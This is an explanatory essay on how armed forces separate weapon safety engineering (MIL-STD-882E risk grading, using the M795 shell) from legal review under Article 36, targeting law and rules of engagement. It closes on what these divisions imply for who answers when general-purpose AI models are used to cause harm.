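# Weapon safety engineering and legal review: who answers for intended harm, and what this implies for general-purpose AI

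## Two separate questions about a weapon

Armed forces check a weapon for two kinds of harm. Different people do each check, and a weapon can pass one and fail the other. Engineers look for harm that nobody wants, such as a shell that explodes on the truck carrying it. They practice system safety, which means finding the hazards in a system and reducing the risk of accidents from design to disposal. Lawyers and commanders ask whether the law permits the harm that the weapon is meant to do.

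The M795, an ordinary artillery shell, illustrates the division. It is a 155 mm high-explosive round that US Army and Marine crews fire from howitzers. It has a steel case, an explosive filling and a fuze, which sets off the filling. The explosion breaks the case into fragments that kill and wound people nearby. That is the shell's intended effect, the harm a weapon does to its target when it works and its users use it as planned. Before an M795 lands on an enemy position, people have to settle four matters about it, some of them years before the shot and some on the same day.

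### Could it explode by accident?

Engineers first ask during design whether a shell could go off in a depot, on the road, in the barrel or on its way to the target. They ask again whenever the shell changes or troops report trouble with it. *In-bore Detonation of Non-standard Ammunition, Testing a Russian T-55 Tank* (Reeves and Scutti, 2010) describes a US Army test in May 2009 in which a warhead exploded inside the tank's gun and killed two of the three crew.

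The engineers' vocabulary is close to everyday speech. Harm covers death, injury, work-related illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to such harm, such as a filling that detonates when a bullet hits the crate. Risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Safety means freedom from conditions that can cause harm, which no live shell could have if the definition is read literally. In practice, the engineers work towards acceptable risk. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American weapon programmes, defines this as risk that an official with the proper authority is willing to accept. It calls an accident a mishap, defined as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage.

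Engineers grade each hazard by severity and likelihood. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and a hazard that could kill even one person is catastrophic. Likelihood runs from frequent to improbable, which usually means less than one in a million. A table converts each pair of grades into a level of risk. A catastrophic accident that is improbable is a medium risk. If the same accident is one grade more likely, the risk is serious, and a representative of the people who will use the weapon must also agree before anyone accepts the risk.

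If the engineers judge the shell unsafe, it usually goes back for redesign. They try to design the hazard out, and where they cannot, they rely on safety devices, warnings and training. If no official is willing to accept the remaining risk, the troops do not receive the shell.

The M795 itself went through a redesign of this sort. An army chemical engineer told Vergun (2013), in *Soldiers to get safer artillery rounds*, that the old filling, TNT, did "pretty poorly" in tests that simulated bullets, fragments and fire. The replacement, IMX-101, is as lethal but far less likely to explode if dropped or shot at, according to the U.S. Army's *Army approves safer explosive to replace TNT* (2010). Troops can also store it closer to where they fight. The engineers deliberately reduced the danger to the army's own soldiers without reducing the danger to the enemy. The army chose the new filling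 partly for its performance, so a shell that killed fewer enemy soldiers would have scored worse.

Even a very reliable shell can malfunction. On 18 October 2025 the Marines fired M795 shells over Interstate 5, the main highway between Los Angeles and San Diego, in a show for the Corps' 250th anniversary. A shell in the first volley burst about 450 metres up, and fragments struck a police car and a police motorcycle but hurt nobody. *'One in a million' shrapnel rain fell on California highway* (Weber, 2026) reported that the Marines' investigators cited a manufacturing tolerance of one defect in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one defect in the sixty shells the organisers had planned to fire was about one in 17,000.

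A manufacturing tolerance describes the fuze as it leaves the factory, though, and reflects little of the conditions on the firing line. According to Task & Purpose's *‘One-in-a-million’ malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode over highway, report finds*, two of the six howitzers stood only 14 feet apart, and several career artillery officers had never seen guns so close together. The investigators thought the crowding or stray electromagnetic energy might have contributed, but they never established the cause. The Marines had concluded in their own risk assessment that the highway did not need to be closed, and the day before the show they had fired thirty live rounds over open traffic. California closed the road for the show anyway, which kept drivers out from under the shells but did not change the odds of an early burst.

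### May the army adopt such a shell at all?

In a weapons review, lawyers assess, before an armed force adopts a weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to carry out these reviews. The United States never joined the treaty but was reviewing weapons before it existed.

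Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the American legal review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The National Security Law Division, a headquarters office, reviews army weapons on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer, and must finish before a weapon reaches the troops. The reviewers ask whether the design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a category the law already bans.

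Unnecessary suffering is suffering beyond what a legitimate military purpose requires. The rule does not protect enemy soldiers from being wounded, even horribly. A shell fragment that puts a gunner out of action serves a military purpose. A fragment that does not show up on X-rays serves that purpose no better and makes the wound harder to treat. A 1980 treaty bans weapons that injure mainly by such fragments. The M795's fragments are steel, which shows up on X-rays. A gun crew can aim the shell at a particular target, so it is not indiscriminate by nature, and no treaty bans high-explosive shells as a class.

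If the reviewers reject a weapon, the army is not allowed to field it. They can also approve a weapon with limits on its use, or recommend particular training or orders to go with it. If soldiers later alter the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the approval lapses and the division has to review it again.

The reviewers judge a type of shell, not its use against a particular hillside or village. They cannot know where a battery will fire it ten years later.

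### Is this attack lawful?

The commander who orders an attack must decide whether it is lawful under targeting law, the part of the law of armed conflict that governs each attack, and must do so again for every target. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), a handbook on the law of armed conflict for soldiers and marines, gives the main rules. Distinction requires both sides to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps a commander must take to reduce the risk to civilians.

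Suppose an enemy mortar is firing from a farmyard and a family is sheltering in the house. The mortar is a military objective and the family is not, so the commander may aim at the mortar but never at the family. Some fragments will probably still reach the house, which proportionality does not forbid outright. The commander has to weigh the expected deaths in the house against the value of silencing the mortar now, and the handbook acknowledges that such weighing often involves "difficult and subjective comparisons". Precautions might mean waiting an hour for the family to leave or using a smaller weapon. Anyone who judges the decision later has to go by what the commander knew at the time.

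Under the U.S. Army's *Legal Support to Operations* (2023), a brigade has a military lawyer who advises on targeting and sits on the boards that plan it. The lawyer owes the commander independent advice on this judgment, but the commander decides. If the attack would be unlawful, the commander calls it off or changes it until it is lawful. The shell stays in stock, and the same battery may lawfully fire it that afternoon at a column of tanks on an empty road.

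### May these troops fire it today?

A lawful attack can still violate orders. Rules of engagement set when, where and how troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. They might forbid artillery fire within a certain distance of a town, or let only a general authorize it. American soldiers and marines must obey these restrictions as well as the law of armed conflict.

The commander issues the rules before the operation, and the operations staff and lawyers help write them. The lawyers also help prepare two accompanying lists, one of places the force must not strike and one of targets it may strike only under restrictions. If the rules don't allow a gun crew to fire, the crew holds fire or asks a higher headquarters for permission. The reason for the restriction may have little to do with law. Allied countries fighting together often add their own conditions, sometimes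 because they interpret the law differently and sometimes because of national policy. Two batteries on the same ridge, with the same shells and the same target in range, can therefore have different orders about whether to fire.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

The burst over Interstate 5 and a burst over an enemy trench are physically much the same. In both, a filling detonates, a case breaks up and fragments come down. Engineers treat the first as a mishap because nobody wanted it there, and the second as the shell working as intended. If a commander deliberately and unlawfully aims the gun at a crowded market, the shell kills people there while working exactly as designed, and reliability engineers would have no defect to trace. The armed forces do not need system safety to catch this case, because the commander is responsible for stopping it and the lawyer for advising against it.

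General-purpose AI models fit this arrangement badly. They can do many kinds of task, and their makers don't fix a single use for them. For example, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language, and the same model can draft a contract, find the error in a computer program or explain how a vaccine works. Its maker did not build it to hurt anyone, so it has no intended effect in the way a shell does, but people can still use it to cause harm.

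A nurse asks a model for the dose of a drug, the model gives a figure ten times too high, and a patient falls ill. This is recognisably an accident, and a safety engineer would know to find the cause, estimate how often it will recur, and change the design. In another case, a swindler asks a model for a letter in the style of a bank, the model writes a convincing one, and a pensioner loses her savings. Here the model did what the user asked, and did it well, without malfunctioning. Making it more accurate or more reliable would make the letter better. A safety discipline built around accidents clearly covers the wrong dose, but it may not cover the letter.

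How much that "may" covers depends on whose intention counts. The swindler meant the harm but the company that made the model did not, so from the company's side the word "accident" could be stretched to cover the letter. A shell seldom raises this difficulty, because the army that adopts it also fires it, and the intention behind an ordinary shot is the army's own. The maker of a public AI model mostly doesn't know the people who use it, and their intentions may differ from its own.

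The other three decisions don't automatically carry over either. Weapons reviews apply to weapons, targeting law to attacks in armed conflict, and rules of engagement to forces under orders, so none of them covers the swindler at a keyboard. A court may punish him once the money is gone, but it is much less clear who is responsible for asking, before the model answers, whether it should help with this harm.

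## What weapon safety engineering counts as harm

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, excludes intended harm by defining a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" harm. A loader's death in an accidental depot explosion is therefore a mishap, but the death of an enemy gunner the crew aimed at is not.

In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard's vocabulary, Rodriguez (2012) reported that the drafters spent a long time agreeing on the definitions. They put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard to stress that people do not normally plan mishaps. Neither definition states whose intention or plan counts. A saboteur who blows up an ammunition depot intends the explosion, but the army that owns the depot does not. Armies can usually leave the question open because they have guards and counter-intelligence officers to deal with saboteurs.

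The second sentence of the definition of a mishap makes an exception by including "negative environmental impacts from planned events". Rodriguez explained that the drafters wanted environmental specialists to be able to use the same method, and much of the damage those specialists deal with is expected. A battery practising on a range, for example, plans every shot, but the shots still leave metal and traces of explosive in the soil. Read literally, the exception also covers combat. If a shell bursts over an enemy trench as planned, kills two soldiers and contaminates the ground, the contamination is a mishap but the deaths are not. The drafters probably did not have that result in mind, but their definition plainly does not depend on how bad the harm is.

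The wording above comes from the 2012 edition of a standard that goes back to 1969. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a version amended in September 2023, called Change 1, as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, and that the Air Force was to draft a new edition if the department's standards council approved.

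### How engineers grade a hazard, and who signs for it

The severity grades put injuries, environmental damage and money on one scale. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical one could put three people in hospital, cause a permanent partial disability, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps start at one lost working day or a $100,000 loss, and anything smaller is negligible. An accident that destroys an empty $10 million aircraft therefore gets the same grade as one that kills a loader or one that kills forty people.

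Each likelihood grade is worded differently for a single item and for a whole fleet or stock. "Occasional", for instance, means likely to happen at some time in the life of one item, and several times across the fleet. When engineers have good figures on how often something happens, they should generally use those instead of the verbal descriptions. A sixth grade, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, and engineers may never assign it on the basis of training, warnings or protective clothing.

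The two grades together give the level of risk:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of weapons and other defence systems, the program manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted by the program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programmes. Only the acquisition executive may accept high risks. This is the senior procurement official of the army, navy or air force, or that official's counterpart for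 the whole department. Serious and high risks also need the agreement of the users' representative, who must be of equivalent rank to the official accepting the risk.

The official has to sign before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. Rodriguez traced this rule to a policy change in March 2007. Until then, programmes accepted the remaining risk once, after they had exhausted their remedies, and then treated the hazard as closed, so nobody kept looking for ways to reduce it. Now a weapon may need separate acceptances for a test, a demonstration and its first issue to troops, and another if accident reports later show a higher risk than the engineers thought.

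All these officials except the users' representative work in procurement. The arrangement makes sense for accidents, because the troops bear much of the danger, benefit from the weapon, and have a representative in the decision. But nobody in the process represents the people the shell is meant to hit.

### A warhead in the matrix

Suppose an engineer ignores the word "unintentional" and enters a shell's intended effect as a hazard. The shell bursts over an enemy position and kills someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The likelihood is frequent, which the standard defines for a whole stock as a mishap that the fleet continuously experiences. If an army fires 5,000 shells a day and only one in a hundred kills anybody, there are still fifty fatal bursts a day. The definition for a single item, "likely to occur often in the life of an item", doesn't suit a shell because a shell explodes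 only once. Catastrophic severity and frequent likelihood together make a high risk, the worst in the table.

The engineer now has to look for remedies in the order the standard sets. The best is to eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material. For a shell, that means leaving out the explosive filling, so that it no longer has a warhead. If this isn't feasible, the engineer should alter the design to make the harm less severe or less likely, perhaps with a smaller charge or lower accuracy. The third option is an engineered feature that interrupts the sequence of events, such as a fuze that will not fire when people are near. The fourth is a device that warns people of the danger, such as a siren on the shell. As a last resort, the army would have to provide signs, training and protective equipment to the enemy, who are the people at risk.

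Each of these steps makes the weapon less effective. The method rests on the assumption that less harm is always better, but the army wants a warhead to do more harm to its target. The two aims would conflict even in ordinary safety work. A more reliable fuze leaves fewer live shells in the ground for a farmer to hit with a plough, which is a safety gain by any definition. But it also makes more shells burst over the enemy, which the engineer would have to record as an increase in risk.

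The wider reading would count the same deaths twice, once as a risk to reduce and once as the performance that prevents engineers from reducing it. A defender could answer, on a fair reading of the text, that the standard already prevents the absurd outcome, because engineers have to reduce risk only within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and killing enemy soldiers is part of a shell's performance. Engineers would note that they could not remove the warhead, the acquisition executive would sign for the high risk, and the programme would carry on. But every effective weapon would then carry a high risk that no engineer could reduce, and the executive's signature would become a formality.

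The signature also wouldn't be a considered judgment on the killing. The matrix doesn't record who dies or what the attack gains, and it gives one death and a hundred deaths the same grade. A commander weighing an attack on a mortar in a farmyard needs to know who would die, how many, and what the attack would gain. The engineers leave out the intended effect because their method can't handle it, and they neither approve nor condemn it by doing so. Nobody has asked an official to accept this risk, so no official has accepted it.

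People can easily miss the difference when a weapon has a safety certificate. The US Air Force has a Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board, which grew out of a group set up in 1965 after a disaster at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam. The Air Force's chief of safety must certify the board's analysis before a new munition enters the inventory. In a memorandum of November 2025, valid for a year at most, the Department of the Air Force clarified the board's role and stated that its safety analysis "does not constitute legal review". Any munition that meets the definition of a weapon must also have a legal review. The same memorandum requires the board to analyse "inadvertent warhead detonation" for every munition it handles, and the word "inadvertent" again limits that work to accidents.

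Swedish practice makes nearly the same distinction. The Swedish Defence Material Administration's *Weapons and Ammunition Safety Handbook* (2020) classifies a shell's detonation at an undesired time or place as a hazardous event. The event is an incident if it hurts nobody and damages nothing, and an accident if it does unacceptable harm. The handbook covers the requirements of international law in a separate section.

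### Civilian harm enters the standard

The American exclusion has been slightly less clear-cut since 2023, when Change 1 amended the safety standard. The amendment was called for in a plan to reduce the harm that US operations do to civilians, which the Secretary of Defense had approved in 2022. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, safety reviews of future weapons were to consider features that help protect civilians. The plan gave three examples: a way to make a weapon harmless, a planned way to abort it after launch, and an explosive yield that the user can reduce.

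These features are useful even when a weapon works perfectly. Suppose an operator sees a bus drive into the target area while a missile is in flight. The missile has no defect, and without an abort function it will hit where the operator aimed it. An engineer who provides that function reduces harm from a weapon in normal use, which the definition of a mishap does not obviously require.

The amendment still excludes harm to the enemy gunner, though. It defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, from military operations during hostilities, with some attention to wider effects such as the loss of essential services. Engineers also deal with civilian harm at a different stage from accidents. They have to find out which requirements on civilian harm apply to a weapon and write them into its specification, as they already do with requirements that shells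 withstand fire and bullets. Hales went through the changes clause by clause, and none of them altered the definition of a mishap.

This leaves it unclear whether a death counts as unintentional when a commander aims at the mortar in the farmyard, expects that fragments may kill someone in the house, and fires anyway. For the environment, the drafters had closed the same gap by counting damage from planned events. They wrote no such rule for people and the amendment did not add one, so an engineer could argue in good faith for either answer.

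In practice, the commander decides how to use what the engineers supply. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), written by two Pentagon officials responsible for this kind of engineering, describes how engineers can contribute to targeting. Its examples include better sensors for identifying a target, computer models of collateral damage, and databases of places the force must not strike. Such tools can make a commander's estimate of civilian deaths more accurate.

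### Consumer products and their misuse

Civilian standards start from a broader idea of harm. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, publish a guide for committees that write product safety standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The word "unintended" does not appear in the definition. Committees must consider a product's intended use, meaning use in line with the information supplied with it. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from "readily predictable human behaviour".

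Under these definitions, a shell that kills an enemy soldier causes harm in its intended use. The guide's order of remedies would then give much the same result as the American one, because it puts inherently safe design before guards and instructions. Committees rarely face this problem because products such as kettles and ladders aren't meant to injure people. Guns are the obvious exception, and have led to their own liability law.

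Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This definition seems broad enough to cover whether, and under what conditions, society accepts the killing of enemy soldiers in war. But the guide leaves the assessment to standards committees and manufacturers, who are to consider such things as cost and suitability for purpose. A standards committee can reasonably judge how much wobble the public will accept in a ladder, but it has no standing to decide whom an army may kill.

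Foreseeable misuse is harder to define, and it bears more directly on products that people use against each other. Someone who cuts a hand while opening a tin with a kitchen knife has misused the knife in a predictable way. Read literally, the definition also covers someone who stabs a neighbour, because the supplier didn't intend that use, it is predictable that some buyers will do it, and the definitions of harm and misuse don't consider the user's motive. A committee that took this reading could recommend knives with rounded tips. However, the guide's examples suggest a narrower reading. They mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may misjudge a danger or be unable to avoid it, whereas an attacker understands the danger and relies on it.

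ISO/IEC Guide 50 (2014), a companion guide on the safety of children around products, explicitly provides no guidance on preventing intentional harm and gives child abuse as the example. It also excludes psychological harm. The standards bodies confirmed the guide in 2023 without a new edition. The exclusion of intentional harm probably reflects the limits of the drafters' competence. A committee can specify the gap between the bars of a cot, but it can write hardly anything about cots that would stop an adult from hitting a child. A less likely reading is that deliberate harm would have fallen within product safety if the guide had not excluded it, since there is no need to exclude what was never included.

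Guide 50 excludes harm intended by the person who does it. When an army leaves a warhead's effect out of its safety analysis, it excludes harm that it intends itself, because it bought the warhead for that effect. The army's reasoning would not justify a knife manufacturer in ignoring attacks with its knives, because nobody at the firm wants the stabbings and a design change could make them less likely without ruining the knife.

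### Could engineers simply name more losses?

Some safety engineers would reject the restriction to accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins the analysis with a list of losses, which can involve anything of value to the stakeholders, including deaths, damaged property, pollution, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. The analysts then work out which states of the system could lead to those losses and what conditions must hold to prevent them. Next they map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for instructions that would be dangerous if given, withheld, or given at the wrong time. The approach covers deliberate acts as well as inadvertent ones, so it extends to security.

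Such an analysis can find a problem even when every part works. Suppose an army lists "we shell a hospital" as a loss. Headquarters adds a new field hospital to its no-strike list, but one battery is still using yesterday's copy. The guns, radios and computers all work, and the battery accurately hits the hospital. Engineers who look only for failed parts would find nothing to repair. An STPA analyst would notice that nobody checks whether the battery has the current list, and might propose that the fire-control computer block any shot until it has compared the target with the latest version. Leveson (2026) argues more generally in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

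This is a strong argument against confining engineers to malfunctions, but a weaker one for including a weapon's intended effect in their work. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, treated "accident", "mishap" and "loss" as synonyms for an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. The army that fires a shell wants and plans the enemy gunner's death, so for the army that death doesn't fit the definition. But if the shell lands harmlessly in a field, the army may well count the failed mission as a loss.

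The stakeholders choose which losses go on the list, so they could still include the gunner's death. But somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are, and an army at war will not consult the gunner, even though he has an obvious stake. Even if everyone involved agreed to list a loss, they would still have to settle who may authorise it. The commander at the farmyard may agree that the family's deaths would be a terrible loss, and the law may still permit the attack. STPA can help ensure that no gun fires without the commander's approval, and it can identify ways the approval process might fail. The rule that a commander must approve, and the limit on how many deaths the commander may accept, have to come from outside the analysis.

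The safety standard leaves the question of who may accept an accidental death to a separate instruction, and the Department of Defense could presumably write another instruction naming the official who may accept an intended death. But that official would need to know what the target is, who is nearby, what the attack would gain and what the law allows. A program manager signing papers years before the shot knows almost none of this. The department would have to give the job to someone close to the operation, with a lawyer to advise, and it already has commanders who do it.

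## Legal review before a weapon is adopted

Lawyers decide whether an army may adopt a weapon. For states that have joined Additional Protocol I, Article 36 of the treaty requires this review in a single sentence. Diplomats had agreed rules against particular weapons and effects, but Lieutenant Colonel Justin McClelland wrote in 2003 that such rules were unlikely to achieve much unless somebody monitored what states were developing. Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons. The idea goes back to 1868, when governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams and promised to consult again as science produced new arms.

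### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it covers every stage from early design to purchase. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains to governments how to carry out the review. It advises a state that makes a weapon to review it at the design stage, again as prototypes change, and in any case before signing a production contract. It advises a state that buys a weapon to finish the review before signing the purchase agreement. Early review saves money, because an army that finds a legal problem late may already own thousands of shells it cannot lawfully use.

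A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state. A country that buys forty-year-old mortars from a neighbour has to review them if its own army has never had that type, and it can't simply adopt the neighbour's or the manufacturer's opinion. A modification or a new treaty can also trigger a review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, would require a review of a modified weapon only if the change is material. On that view, making a drone lighter to save fuel requires no new review, but adapting software that defended a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks does require one.

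Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. Lawyers now usually take a means to be equipment that harms nobody by itself but directly affects an army's ability to attack, such as a surveillance system that supplies information for targeting. A method is a planned way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude. Equipment with both civilian and military uses is harder to classify. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected answers from nine countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. Germany answered that it decides case by case whether to review such equipment, and may do so if the intended use clearly contributes to warfare.

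The state must then determine whether using the weapon would break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. The same weapon can therefore pass review in one country and fail in another. A party to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has to reject such a mine, but the United States never joined that treaty, so an American reviewer has to judge the mine under other rules.

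The words "in some or all circumstances" make the duty more demanding. Poison is always unlawful, but most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. Without the word "some", a reviewer could approve any weapon that had a single conceivable lawful use. With it, the reviewer has to identify the circumstances in which using the weapon would be unlawful and address them, usually by recommending restrictions. The Belgian review commission did this with non-lethal projectiles, which include rubber bullets. Engineers fired them at dummies and modelled the impact on the human body, and the commission used the results to recommend guidelines on safe firing distances. Dutch reviewers reported that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions.

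### The tests, in order

A reviewer starts by checking whether a treaty or customary law already specifically bans the weapon. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no relevant treaty. Banned weapons include poison, biological and chemical weapons, and lasers designed to blind. If a specific ban applies and binds the state, the review ends.

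Even this step can lead to disputes. The ICRC regards the ban on bullets that expand in the body as customary law. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) disagreed in its answers to SIPRI. It had reviewed the matter in 2013 and concluded that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. It argued, among other things, that their wide use by police forces suggests governments do not consider them inherently cruel.

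If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, beginning with the ban on unnecessary suffering. States agree that a weapon breaks this rule if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, but they differ over how to judge other weapons. Many weigh the expected injury against the military need, and some also ask whether another weapon would meet that need. The reviewer needs medical evidence, such as the size of the wound, the likely death rate, and whether an ordinary field hospital could recognise and treat the injury. There is no agreed figure at which a weapon fails. An unfamiliar kind of injury requires more evidence than a familiar one, such as a fragment wound.

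The reviewer also asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if nobody can aim it at a particular military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the example of the bombs that Japan attached to long-range balloons in the Second World War and let drift on the wind. Most weapons pass, because the test concerns what a weapon can do when used competently. A rocket that devastates a square kilometre may be lawful against tanks in a desert but almost impossible to use lawfully against a command post in a town. Lawand and colleagues advise reviewers to attach conditions to the use of such a weapon, which the armed force then writes into its rules of engagement. The commander must still judge whether a particular strike is lawful.

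A separate rule in Additional Protocol I protects the natural environment from widespread, long-term and severe damage that an army intends or should expect. The damage must meet all three conditions, so fire damage that lasted a week in one valley would not qualify. Reviewers ask how long the damage would last, whether it could be reversed, and how it would affect civilians. Engineers use a far lower threshold, since the American safety standard counts even the contamination of a practice range as a mishap. None of the three main questions in American legal reviews is specifically about the environment. The ICRC lists the United States as an apparent "persistent objector" to the customary version of the rule, meaning a state that has opposed a rule consistently enough not to be bound by it.

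The final test, the Martens clause, is the most disputed. It dates from 1899 and says that in cases no treaty covers, people remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawand and colleagues say a reviewer should treat a weapon as contrary to the clause if no existing rule covers it but the weapon in itself offends humanity or public conscience. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the clause no independent legal effect. In its view, the clause only confirms that customary principles continue to apply, and reviewers already apply those principles when they ask about suffering and discrimination.

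The disagreement would matter most for a weapon that wounds in a completely new way. Under the ICRC's reading, a reviewer could reject such a weapon before governments had written any rule about it. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in 1996, when it called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But nobody has settled how to measure the public conscience, and a government lawyer who rejected a weapon for that reason alone would come close to making law. Other countries' reviewers seem to avoid the problem. The Belgian commission keeps the clause in mind but doesn't consider it separately, and Dutch reviewers take ethics into account, though they may not call it that.

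### Why reviewers judge normal use

A review covers only the weapon's normal or expected use. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says states need not analyse every possible misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited". A soldier can murder a prisoner with a rifle, for example. If reviews counted such misuse, every weapon would be unlawful in some circumstances, and the reviews would not help states decide which rifle to buy. The murder already breaks a separate rule that binds the soldier directly. The state that approves the rifle can also train, restrict and punish its soldiers, because they are under orders.

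Expected use includes how the army plans to fight with the weapon, as well as the use described in the maker's brochure. If the brochure describes accurate fire at trenches but the army intends to shell towns from extreme range, the reviewer has to examine the shelling of towns. American reviewers look at the "concept of employment", the service's own plan for using the weapon. If the plan for a booby-trap suggests that troops might attach it to a religious object, which a treaty forbids, the reviewer would advise training or standing procedures to prevent this.

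The standard is harder to apply to abuse that is forbidden but predictable. An army might buy tear gas grenades for riots, although its soldiers have repeatedly used the previous model to drive enemy fighters out of bunkers. Both the law and the army's manual forbid tear gas as a method of warfare, so this is hardly normal use, but anyone who had read the incident reports would expect it. Product safety committees would probably call it reasonably foreseeable misuse and take it into account. Lawand and colleagues recommend a fresh review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, which would give a lawyer reason to examine such abuse, but they do not specify how common it must become before it counts as expected.

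### Who does the work

American reviews go back at least to the First World War, when army lawyers advised that a new armour-piercing bullet was lawful, although pilots hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured. The Department of Defense has formally required reviews since 1974. The U.S. Army's current rules, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), usually known as Army Regulation 27-53, cover any intended development or purchase of a weapon, including off-the-shelf goods and urgently needed equipment. The Judge Advocate General's office carries out the reviews. The regulation includes cyber weapons, and the Air Force has required reviews of cyber capabilities since at least 2011.

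Reviewers depend heavily on information from the people who want the weapon. According to the department's 2017 answers, a navy command that asks for a review must list the weapon's parts, explain exactly how sailors will use it, and describe its effects on the human body. It must also compare the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers have already reviewed. Army reviewers can ask for more information, including from the Surgeon General, the army's senior doctor. In the Netherlands, reviewers usually leave reliability to the procurement staff, who already check it for the safety of Dutch personnel, though a few legal questions depend on failure rates.

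American reviewers cannot impose restrictions themselves. Other offices write the rules of engagement and the training manuals, so the reviewer advises on what those should contain. An unfavourable opinion still matters, because department policy does not allow a purchase that would break international law, and even an urgent purchase needs a review. Some systems fall outside the definitions of what must be reviewed. The Navy reviews the weapons on its ships and aircraft but not the ships and aircraft themselves, and the Air Force has excluded intercontinental ballistic missiles because it considers them launch platforms. The department has no general requirement to review new methods of warfare, but its lawyers do so when they think it appropriate.

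Sweden has also reviewed weapons since 1974, but it gives the work to an independent body, the Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects, and sets out the procedure in a published ordinance. The government chooses the members, who include lawyers, doctors, military experts and specialists in arms technology. The armed forces, the procurement agency and other authorities must report all their weapon projects, and the delegation also covers purchases by the police and the coast guard. It does two or three reviews a year. If a project fails the review, the delegation urges the agency to change the design, choose another weapon or limit its use. The agency can appeal to the government.

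The delegation is less independent in practice than on paper. It works from documents that the requesting agency supplies, though it can ask for more. Its specialists in arms technology come from the procurement agency and the defence research agency, which must both submit their own projects to it. Its decisions are not legally binding. An outside reviewer does not necessarily have more power to stop a purchase than an internal one. In New Zealand, the reviewer is the armed forces' own Director of Defence Legal Services, and no weapon may enter service without the director's approval.

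### The case of the blinding lasers

In September 1988 the US Army's senior lawyer, Major General Hugh Overholt, signed an opinion on lasers as weapons against people. The opinion, which appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), covered such weapons in general rather than a particular one. Overholt concluded that deliberately blinding an enemy soldier would not cause unnecessary suffering. Lawyers for the navy and the air force agreed.

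Overholt started from existing law, which allows an army to kill enemy soldiers and does not require that wounds heal by the end of the war. Bullets, mines and shell fragments had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and had often killed people too. Overholt considered a laser injury more humane because it did not kill.

Overholt also argued in the opinion that any ban would be contradictory. Troops could lawfully aim a laser rangefinder at an enemy tank, even if it blinded soldiers riding on the outside, so he thought it would make no sense to forbid them to use a laser against a soldier walking ten metres away. Other governments had also shown little interest in Swedish and Swiss proposals to condemn or prohibit blinding lasers. Overholt took this as a sign that such weapons were lawful, since nobody would need to regulate something that was already illegal.

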